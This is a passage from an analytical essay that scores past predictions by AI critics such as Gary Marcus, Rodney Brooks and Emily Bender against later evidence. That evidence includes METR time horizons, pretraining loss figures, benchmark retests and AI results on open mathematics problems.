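- Recent work at DeepMind and elsewhere on models larger than GPT-3 had found that scaling began to falter on truthfulness, toxicity, reasoning and common sense.
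- The scaling laws that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published in 2020 were about predicting words, which is not the same as comprehension.
- Those laws were observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law arguably had.

As a remedy, he proposed combining deep learning with symbol manipulation, in which programs apply explicit rules to explicit representations, as algebra does. He pointed to a 2021 contest in the dungeon game NetHack, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one.

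The essay is easier to score than the 2018 paper because the word "already" ties its claim about scaling limits to March 2022. Scaling had not run into its limits by then, whatever happened afterwards. OpenAI showed GPT-4 to Bill Gates five months after the essay appeared and released it a year after the essay. Marcus later called GPT-4 a huge advance.

### Brooks and the successor to deep learning

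On January 1, 2018, Brooks predicted that by 2020 the popular press would start to run "stories that the era of Deep Learning is over". He reprinted the prediction in a 2026 post, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

At the start of 2020, Brooks thought press coverage was close to meeting his prediction but had not yet done so. A year later he counted it as met, because some outlets, such as *The Economist*, had accepted that deep learning had been "oversold". The headline he cited was about people starting to understand AI's limitations. A newspaper can call a technology oversold without thinking its era is over, so the prediction failed as worded, though a lenient grader might give it half a point. Either way, the prediction was about press coverage, and anyone who took it as a forecast about the technology would have been badly misled.

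Brooks also predicted that a "generally agreed upon" next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge no earlier than 2023 and no later than 2027. He added that somebody was already working on it and had published papers about it. In January 2024 he said the prediction had come true, identifying large language models as the next big thing and "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) as the key paper. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) also counted the prediction among his successes.

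Language models are a form of deep learning, which makes the prediction hard to judge. The 2017 paper introduced the transformer, a neural network with many layers whose parameters developers adjust by the same basic procedure as before. In January 2022, in a passage that the blog New Savanna (2022) reproduced, Brooks described the entry as a successor "to replace Deep Learning, as the go to hot topic in AI". Language models qualify if "hot topic" means the term people talk about most. If it means a different technique, nothing has replaced deep learning yet, and the prediction runs until the end of 2027.

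Brooks's earlier comments on these models also reduce the credit he deserves. He correctly predicted when the excitement would come, but was wrong about its cause until it had arrived. In the scorecard for January 2021, he compared GPT-3 to a ouija board, wrote that there was "really nothing there", and predicted that its rants would keep it out of any serious product. He saw no real candidate for the next big thing. ChatGPT, built on a descendant of GPT-3, appeared less than two years later. Even at the start of 2023, his guess for the next big thing was neuro-symbolic AI, the kind of hybrid Marcus favours.

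### Diminishing returns and GPT-5

Late in 2024, people inside the industry began to discuss whether AI was reaching a ceiling. The investor Marc Andreessen said in November that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, mentioned a debate over whether scaling laws had hit a wall, and said they were empirical observations, not physical laws. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, quoted both as signs that he had been right. Neither speaker was a critic of AI, so their remarks don't count toward any critic's record, but they show that some people in the industry took the narrow claim seriously by then.

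In *'Not on the Best Path'*, an interview from about the same time, Hoffmann told Marcus that several people in the field now saw diminishing returns. Marcus replied that he had coined the phrase in the 2022 essay. But his own 2018 paper opens with a quotation from December 2017 in which François Chollet, then at Google, says that deep learning had entered "diminishing returns territory" in vision and speech. By late 2024, people had been giving this warning for seven years, during which GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 were released. Like the recurring warnings of an AI winter, it was likely to coincide with a slowdown eventually.

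Marcus made a more specific version of the prediction in February 2025. He wrote that adding data and computing power was "no longer bringing the massive returns it once did". He accepted that test-time compute, the approach behind o1 and o3, would help for a while. But he thought it helped in mathematics and programming because developers in those fields could generate endless problems with checkable answers, and that it was unlikely to work in the open-ended real world.

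OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" the launch. In the Fortune article *'It's almost tragic'* (Lichtenberg, 2025), Marcus called the model "underwhelming" and a "disappointment", though he said it was not a bad model. He said it was not the leap people had been led to expect, and that this should have surprised nobody who had followed his argument since 2022. Many readers took the episode as proof of a plateau.

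People were disappointed when they compared GPT-5 with its advertising. OpenAI had already released much of the improvement over GPT-4 in reasoning models such as o3, so GPT-5 looked like a small step. Two weeks after the launch, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, more usefully compared progress in 2025 with earlier expectations and the historical rate. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, but it had not happened. Developers had completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's without any very large jump. Yet by the measure Greenblatt trusted most, progress in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate.

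### METR's time horizons

That measure comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to complete each one. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, of roughly this form:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for a task, p(t) is the model's chance of completing it, and β describes how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the length of task that the model completes half the time, so p(h) = 1/2. If progress leveled off, each doubling of h would take longer.

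The horizon has been doubling faster. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. If the horizon had kept doubling every 210 days from March 2025, it would have been between seven and eight hours in November 2026.

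The absolute figures are much less certain than the trend. Few of METR's tasks take a person a day or more, and METR often has to estimate how long those tasks take because nobody was timed on them. In January 2026 it enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of them were eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). Shortly afterwards, the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, warned that the tests could barely distinguish between models at that level.

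ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much this matters in an outside reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, which allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Dividing 27 hours by 2.3 gives nearly 12 hours, still well above the old trend. One possible bias remains untested. If METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, their speed would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong.

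A horizon of 27 hours also does not mean that a model can replace a person for 27 hours, because the model fails half of the tasks of that length. That failure rate would be intolerable in many jobs and is compatible with Marcus's complaints about reliability. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people share a chart about software tasks as though it showed that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers. The November 2026 update also covered some work that is harder to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so the models' judgment is still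 improving, though it lags behind their performance on checkable work.

This is strong evidence against the broad claim. If AI had levelled off in 2022, in 2024 or with GPT-5, models could not have gone from hour-long tasks to day-long tasks in 20 months. It is poor evidence about pretraining, because a time horizon reflects everything developers do to a model, including later training and the tools they give it.

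### The pretraining record

The natural measure of progress in pretraining is the loss, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". It does the same for every token in a test set. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, and lower is better.

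On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's loss figures since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The later model that began to produce important results in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76. These losses mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a 37% chance, GPT-4 40%, and the later model 47%.

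Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out one internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the first rate and about one at the second. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published a chart in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in which Anthropic's loss also falls over time. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, is the Jared Kaplan whose scaling laws Marcus criticised in 2022.

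The years before the break are the best evidence Marcus has. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that the pretraining of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differed little. OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from what it did after pretraining. The main exception was GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. Raschka concluded from the same chart that pretraining had never plateaued and had only become boring. Both descriptions fit a line that slopes gently downwards, but a critic who said in early 2025 that pretraining was bringing much less than before was right about OpenAI.

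Whether pretraining had hit a wall depends on whether OpenAI kept adding data and computing power for little gain or stopped adding them. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies paused because reasoning training offered similar gains for a tiny fraction of the cost. It quotes Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, as saying that "pre-training isn't dead" and would be worth scaling again once the returns on reasoning fell to its level. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, instead claims that OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and used the computing power it had meanwhile acquired to catch up quickly. Both accounts explain the slow years and the sudden fall in 2026, and in both, pretraining had not reached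 a permanent limit.

Raschka says that plotting loss against the computing power used in training would settle the matter. The narrow claim is about how much a company gains from each additional unit of computing, but OpenAI published only its gains for each year. Better methods could explain more of the fall in 2026 than scale does. If so, Marcus could still argue that scale alone was not enough, but he could no longer argue that pretraining was exhausted.

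The figures have weaknesses. OpenAI took the test text from its own code and has acknowledged that the amount was small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens. The newer scheme tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, each harder to guess, so without a correction the chart would understate progress between those two models and exaggerate the stall.

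Loss is also a limited guide to ability. Marcus argued in 2022 that predicting words is different from comprehension, and on that view no fall in loss could refute him. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Kaplan notes that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Much of the progress since 2024 came from that stage.

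### Did the critics' own remedies produce the gains?

Marcus cited this progress in his defence. In February 2025, six months before GPT-5, he reviewed the 2022 essay in *Five ways in which the last 3 months* and said it had been vindicated on five counts.

Marcus first claimed credit for saying that pure scaling would not lead to AGI and that scaling laws were only empirical generalisations. He is right about the laws. It is now impossible to say whether scaling alone could have reached AGI, because the companies added other methods before finding out. He also pointed out that there had been only one more huge advance, GPT-4, and still no GPT-5. But he conceded that the essay had not predicted exactly one leap and that he had been agnostic about the number. The essay was compatible with any number of leaps, so it earns no credit for there having been one. His point that models still hallucinated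 and made reasoning errors concerns particular weaknesses of language models, not the pace of improvement. He also claimed credit for predicting the price war between AI companies, but acknowledged that he had spelled out that prediction only in later articles.

Marcus had written that AI would need techniques beyond pure language models, preferably neurosymbolic ones, and he later argued that companies had adopted them. If they had, the gains after 2024 support his view.

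The first half of this is well supported. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3. The two models had almost the same loss after pretraining, yet o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o only 127. The gain must have come from elsewhere, and Lorica attributes much of it to reinforcement learning. The timing also supports this explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that the leading score on a capability index kept by the research group Epoch AI began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. That speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's showed a similar one only in late 2025, which suggests that each company's models began improving faster when it took up large-scale reasoning training.

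Calling that training neurosymbolic is a stretch. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks which answers are correct, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the reasoning that led to those answers more likely. Marcus's example was the Chinese company DeepSeek's model R1, which was trained with a "rule-based reward system". Those rules grade the answers but are not part of the finished model, which is still a neural network that generates one token at a time. In 2022 Marcus recommended a system that itself stores symbols and operates on them, and by that standard R1 is deep learning with automatically graded answers. He has a better case with AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which he described as a hybrid in the 2022 essay.

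Tools are an even better example, because ordinary software is symbol manipulation in the sense Marcus had in mind. Models now write and run programs, search the web and use calculators. A model that runs a program to do arithmetic avoids a weakness that Marcus correctly identified. There is a little evidence that tool use matters. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four measures of capability around the arrival of reasoning models. The exception was WeirdML V2, which gives models no external tools. Epoch AI cautions that it had only about a year of earlier data for that test, too little to detect a change reliably.

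The same analysis gives some support to Marcus's warning that reasoning training would struggle outside mathematics and programming. The three measures that accelerated were concentrated in those two fields, where a program can check the answers. METR's results on judgment, from a year or more later, are also consistent with the warning. This forecast has held up better than anything Marcus wrote about AI hitting a wall, but predicting uneven progress is a much weaker claim than predicting that progress will stop.

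The title of Marcus's 2022 essay was about deep learning, but by February 2025 he was defending a narrower claim about "pure scaling of LLMs". Reasoning models and models that use tools are still deep learning. He admitted that he had written the essay "too soon" and had not anticipated how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's program for writing researched reports, might work.

### Scoring the plateau predictions

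The scores below are only for Marcus and Brooks, so they don't measure how well STS scholars forecast. The entry in Galanos's thesis about a saturation of applications is not in the table because it concerns the uses of AI more than its abilities. Ed Zitron's claims that models had stopped improving are part of an argument about money, so they belong with his financial forecasts.

In the table, predictions hedged with "may well be" or "perhaps" count as 60% forecasts, and unhedged ones count as 90%. Each penalty is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if the prediction came true, 0 if it didn't), as in the Brier score.

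| Prediction | Probability | Outcome | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2018: deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" (broad) | 60% | Failed | 0.36 |
| Brooks, 2018: press stories by 2020 that the deep-learning era is over | 90% | Failed on the wording | 0.81 |
| Brooks, 2018: a new "hot topic" in 2023–2027 | 90% | Right | 0.01 |
| Brooks, 2018: a new technique in place of deep learning by 2027 | 90% | Open | – |
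| Marcus, 2022, text: language models may already be near the limits of scaling (narrow) | 60% | Failed with GPT-4 | 0.36 |
| Marcus, 2022, title: deep learning is hitting a wall (broad) | 90% | Failed | 0.81 |
| Marcus, February 2025: no more massive returns from scaling alone, to the end of 2025 (narrow) | 90% | Right, at least for OpenAI | 0.01 |
| The same, to the end of 2026 | 90% | Probably failed | 0.81 |

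Several rows are different readings of the same statement, so averaging the column would be a mistake. Counting flat statements as 80% instead would change 0.81 to 0.64 and 0.01 to 0.04, but the order would stay the same.

The two rows for February 2025 differ only in the deadline. Marcus gave none, and his forecast would have been scored as excellent at the end of 2025. A plateau is by definition lasting, which is a reason to prefer the later deadline. The last row includes "probably" because OpenAI has not shown how much of the improvement in 2026 came from scale and how much from better methods. If nearly all of it came from methods, the narrow claim would still hold, but few people in 2022 would have been interested in a claim that allowed pretraining to keep improving for reasons other than size.

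The two rows for 2022 show how much the title hurt Marcus. His text was cautious enough to lose only 0.36, but the dispute was about the title. LeCun replied that AI was not "hitting a wall", and three years later Marcus was still defending the essay by its title. Critics who want credit for their hedges need to put them in the parts people will quote, such as the title.

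## Predictions of what language models could never do

Critics who announced a plateau made a claim about timing. Others have argued that language models lack something because of how developers train them, and that no larger model of the same kind could ever have it. Their claim can be tested without a deadline if they say beforehand which tasks require what the models are said to lack. One clear success at such a task would then refute it.

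The main proponents are linguists, computer scientists and Marcus. STS scholars such as Bareis borrowed their account of language models.

### The argument from form

According to the essay *To Dissect an Octopus*, the debate began with a blog post and a response to it, which set off a long discussion on Twitter in 2018. Bender and Koller (2020) set out the argument in full in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They objected to researchers writing that models "understand" or "comprehend" text, because such words feed hype in the press.

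"Climbing towards NLU" defines form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page. It defines meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people can use them to evoke. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. That intent concerns something outside language, which may be physical, such as a window the speaker wants open, or abstract, such as a bank account.

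The argument has three premises:

1. Meaning links expressions to something outside language.
2. A language model, by definition, trains only on predicting strings of text, so it receives nothing but form.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information to work out what the expressions are linked to.

If all three premises are true, a language model cannot learn meaning from any amount of text. Predicting its behaviour requires a further premise, that a system which has not learned meaning will eventually show this in what it does. Bender and Koller accept this premise too, writing that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test".

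"Climbing towards NLU" illustrates its argument with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. An octopus taps the undersea cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict how B will answer A. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

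The octopus can pass as B while A only wants to chat. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but it can repeat something B used to say, such as "Cool idea, great job!" A accepts the reply because A reads meaning into it. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus can't give a useful answer.

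Most of the dispute is about the third premise. People write about the world, so patterns in their text contain some information about it. Bender and Koller accept that models learn much grammar from plain text, and an opponent will ask why they couldn't learn facts about bears the same way. Bender and Koller reply that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and response. That follows only if memorising is the only alternative to understanding, but a short rule can also cover infinitely many cases, as the rule for addition does.

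Bender and Koller also cite research showing that children learn words by attending to the same object as an adult, and learn little language from television. This is good evidence about children, but a model trains on far more text than any child hears. Bender and Koller maintain that the quantity makes no difference. Yet the octopus in their thought experiment seems helpless partly because it has heard so little, mostly small talk between two people, whereas a real model has also been trained on survival manuals.

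### Bears and arithmetic

Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. One of its suggestions was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also had it complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM" (language model).

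This is their clearest forecast, and it failed almost immediately. The 2020 version of GPT-3, which was still a pure language model, could add two-digit numbers after seeing a few examples. That August, Marcus and his colleague Ernest Davis, who were looking for its faults, asked it how many frogs are on a log if there are six, two leave, and then three join. It correctly answered seven. If "we would argue" is read as 90% confidence, the penalty is 0.81.

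Two of Bender and Koller's other tests are harder to score. In one, a model trains on all the Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub and must then work out what a program will output. In the other, a model trains on English text and, separately, on unlabelled photographs, and must then answer questions about a picture. Current models can do both tasks, but they were not trained under those conditions. They have trained on pictures with captions, and the code on GitHub includes tests that pair inputs with outputs, which Bender and Koller concede would give a suitably equipped learner a partial link to meaning.

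They make a similar concession about models that train on reading-comprehension questions with marked answers. Developers now train chatbots on human ratings, images and problems with checkable solutions, so the second premise is false for nearly every model people use. The success of these models therefore can't refute the strict argument of 2020, and that argument gives no reason to predict that they will fail.

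### Stochastic parrots

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, gave the argument its popular form. Most of the paper is about other things: the energy that training consumes, the prejudices in text from the internet, and datasets too large for anyone to document. But it also describes a language model as a system "for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". (Stochastic means governed by chance.)

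According to the paper, models "only have success in tasks that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". This is not a forecast unless someone names the tasks in advance, because whenever a model succeeds, a defender can conclude that manipulating form was enough. Researchers whom the paper cites had tested a specific task. They found that BERT, an early Google model, did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments, but when they altered the questions so that single words no longer gave the answers away, its score fell to chance.

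Bender and colleagues predicted well how people would use the models. They expected developers to keep building larger ones as long as size improved performance, and they warned of services that would write term papers automatically. In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Marcus reported that people were using it to write term papers.

In popular use, "stochastic parrot" came to mean that a model can only recombine pieces of text it has seen, and people applied the phrase to chatbots of every kind. This claim about behaviour is stronger than the strict argument of 2020, and it can be tested against later models.

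### The test questions for GPT-2 and GPT-3

The philosophical argument did not include a list of tasks, but Marcus (2020) supplied one in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*. He treated GPT-2 as a test of John Locke's idea that the mind starts as a blank slate and learns everything from experience. He gave the model the beginnings of sentences to complete. One described putting two trophies on a table and adding another, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. Marcus concluded that it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

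GPT-3 came out a few months later with about a hundred times as many parameters. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis (2020) published six of GPT-3's failures. In one prompt, someone with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer's trousers are stained, and GPT-3 had the lawyer wear a bathing suit to court. Marcus and Davis wrote that the model "learns correlations between words, and nothing more".

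They anticipated the objection that GPT-3 had the knowledge all along, since it got the juice question right when they turned it into a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures. They replied that users can't know in advance which wording will work. That reply is a strong argument that GPT-3 was unreliable but a weaker one that it lacked understanding, because people also do better when they know what a question is for.

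Several people later gave the same questions to newer models:

| Questions | Model | Graded by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 that GPT-2 had failed | GPT-3, 2022 version | Alexander | 5 to 7 right |
| 6 that GPT-3 had failed | GPT-3, 2022 version | Alexander | 4.5 right |
| 80, including earlier successes | GPT-3, 2022 version | Davis and Marcus | 40 right, 8 flawed, 32 wrong |
| The same 9 and 6 | GPT-4, 2023 | A LessWrong user | 15 right |

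The blogger Scott Alexander's *My Bet* argued from the first two results that making models larger fixes such errors. Davis and Marcus (2022) objected in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* that retesting only past failures can reveal improvement but not deterioration. When they reran their whole collection of tests, the success rate had risen only from 45% to 50%, and the new version now answered that there were five frogs on the log.

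Their objection is sound, but their own figures are weak evidence too. A rise of five percentage points on 80 questions could easily be chance. They also marked strictly, failing one answer that was "fine except for the suggestion that you ask for a fork". The questions were not a fair sample either. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis (2020) explained that they had first tried the questions on a game that ran on GPT-3 and discarded those it answered sensibly. They called the resulting totals "essentially meaningless".

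A more serious worry is that OpenAI had trained its models on the published questions. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) reports that GPT-3, which had earlier given various nonsensical answers to a question about a spurious correlation involving Donald Trump's tweets, now gave the same sensible answer every time. The same suspicion came up in the discussion of *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, which reported 15 right answers out of 15. One commenter reworded a couple of the questions and found that GPT-4 did just as well. Another pointed out that articles about the failures contain GPT-3's bad answers, not good ones, so a model that learned the right answer from them would be doing more than copying. Alexander had also tried a similar example alongside each original. These checks were small, but they all suggest that training on the published questions was not the main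 explanation for the improvement.

In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander quotes Marcus as accepting that "for any given example, the probability of a correct answer has gone up", but seeing no reason to think that the underlying problem had gone away. Marcus's position is coherent, because a better version of ELIZA, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s, could fix any particular blunder and still be nothing like a human mind. Alexander allowed that Marcus might be right. But if fixing every example leaves the underlying problem untouched, the examples were poor evidence of that problem.

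The questions failed within three years as forecasts about particular tasks. Marcus's conclusion that developers needed a different approach is harder to judge, because OpenAI trained GPT-4 on human feedback as well as making it larger than GPT-3.

### Seven predictions for GPT-4

*What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4* (Marcus, 2022), published on Christmas Day, made seven "dark predictions" about GPT-4, which Marcus had not yet seen. He guaranteed that it would blow people's minds, but expected the old faults to persist because he had heard that its design was essentially the same as GPT-3's.

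| Prediction | Verdict for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| It will still make stupid errors that are hard to foresee | Right |
| It will solve many old test questions, but its reasoning will be unreliable, especially in long scenarios | Right |
| Hallucinations will be common and easy to induce | Right |
| Nobody will be able to connect its output reliably to other programs | Half right: developers connected it, but had to guard against errors |
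| It will not be AGI, and without aids will not drive a car reliably or beat Cicero, Meta's program for the board game Diplomacy | Right |
| Aligning AI with human values will remain an unsolved problem | Right |
| Within a decade, the field will turn from pure scaling to combining language models with other techniques | Open until the end of 2032 |

If each prediction is assigned a 90% probability, the six that are settled give a Brier score of about 0.04. Counting the half-right one as a failure would raise it to 0.14. This is much better than Marcus's record of predicting walls and plateaus in AI progress. He also correctly predicted that GPT-4 would pass the old test questions, three months before it did.

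Most of the predictions were fairly safe, however. Six were that a known fault would survive for one more generation, and few engineers in 2023 would have expected hallucinations to disappear. None of the predictions included a rate. A model that invents a source in one of every 3 answers and one that does so in one of every 300 both have a hallucination problem, but the difference would matter a great deal to a user.

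Because the predictions don't specify rates, they can be reused for each new model. Marcus reported in *Review of past predictions* (2025) that they had "largely held true" for every model released in 2024. Before GPT-5 appeared, he republished the essay in *What to expect when you're expecting*, substituting "GPT-5" for "GPT-4" and cutting a few lines. The prediction about connecting models to other programs has been the least accurate, since current models routinely operate software themselves.

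### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

A bet with stated terms is the best remedy for vague predictions. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage agreed to bet on ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI systems can perform at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to one Marcus chooses. At those stakes, the bet only makes sense for Brundage if he thinks his chance of winning is above 91%. According to the terms, readers should not infer Marcus's confidence from the odds.

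The tasks fall into three levels of difficulty:

- Four need the abilities of an ordinary adult: following a new film, following a new novel, writing short biographies and obituaries without invented facts, and learning almost any new video game within hours.
- Two need an expert: writing legal briefs without invented cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
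- Four need the most capable people: writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar, making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

The bet allows some tailoring, but ten entirely separate systems would not count. A panel of judges has wide discretion and may credit a system with a task nobody has bothered to try if the system could do it at modest cost. The bet excludes physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the outcome doesn't depend on progress in robotics.

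In *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, an early forecast by 54 Metaculus users gave Marcus an 83% chance. The bet is still open, but the outlook for Brundage has improved, especially on proofs. After a mathematician questioned the original wording, the two men proposed a test in which the AI would have to correctly translate all of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. A system that can do this should be able to translate 20 papers.

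Even so, proof translation and all six ordinary and expert tasks would give Brundage only seven tasks. He also needs a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery, produced with little or no human involvement. A discovery looks most likely. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had found, with no human input, the core of an algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which many results in computer science had rested. The judges would have to decide whether this is a scientific discovery of Nobel calibre.

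Brundage also loses if AI fails more than two of the tasks, and several of the easier ones require near-perfect reliability. A system that writes superb legal briefs but occasionally cites a nonexistent case would fail the task.

### Answers that nobody had written down

If a model can only recombine text it has seen, it should do badly on questions whose answers nobody has written down. Open problems in mathematics are a good test, because their solutions can't be in the training data.

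In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it.

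These results surprised people who expected far more from AI than Marcus did. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews a January 2026 forecast that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer the forecaster thought the prediction had clearly failed, but after looking more closely decided the case was more ambiguous.

Mathematics is also a fair test by Bender and Koller's own standards, since they treat arithmetic as an external world that language can be about. Their best point about the octopus was that the islander supplied all the meaning in its replies. That objection doesn't apply when a program checks a proof, because the program rejects any proof with a gap, however fluent the text around it.

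The models surely recombined known techniques, as human mathematicians do, and a defender of the parrot image can point to this. But if recombination can produce a proof that specialists had failed to find for 80 years, calling a model's work recombination no longer implies any limit on what the model can do. The stronger defence is that these systems are not pure language models, because their developers also trained them on problems with checkable answers. This defends the strict argument of 2020 but not the popular claim about chatbots.

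Puzzles provide a second kind of evidence. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%. Those results strongly supported critics who thought that models couldn't cope with novelty. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3%, according to Mowshowitz. Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Some of that last gain came from the adaptation, and the standard scores still leave room for improvement, but the progress since March shows that the task was not beyond models in principle.

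Bender has kept to the claim about understanding, repeating it with Hanna in *The AI Con* two years after GPT-4 correctly answered 15 of Marcus's questions. The 2020 paper already contains a way to reconcile the claim with such successes. Bender and Koller discuss programs that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without any translated examples. They write that if such programs became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they suggest that accurate translation might not require understanding. Someone who reasons this way about every task is no longer predicting how programs will behave, which leaves open whether anything could count against the claim.

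### Faults that persisted

The critics' descriptions of specific faults have held up much better than their claims about limits. The clearest example is that models invent facts, or hallucinate. In 2022 ChatGPT explained that churros are good for surgery because their compact size allows greater precision. Habryka, who marked down most of Marcus's forecasts for 2024, gave him full marks for predicting that nobody would find a robust solution to hallucinations that year. How often models invent facts depends on the questions and on whether the model can look things up, so there is no single rate.

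Error rates on whole tasks are more informative, and they remain high. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI graded six recent models on tasks from its own research. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Fable averaged 82% against that standard and Astra 65%, a gap that buyers could not have foreseen from Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, where the two roughly tie. Marcus complained in *GPT-4's successes, and GPT-4's failures* (2023) that nobody could anticipate which problems a model would get right, and the complaint still holds.

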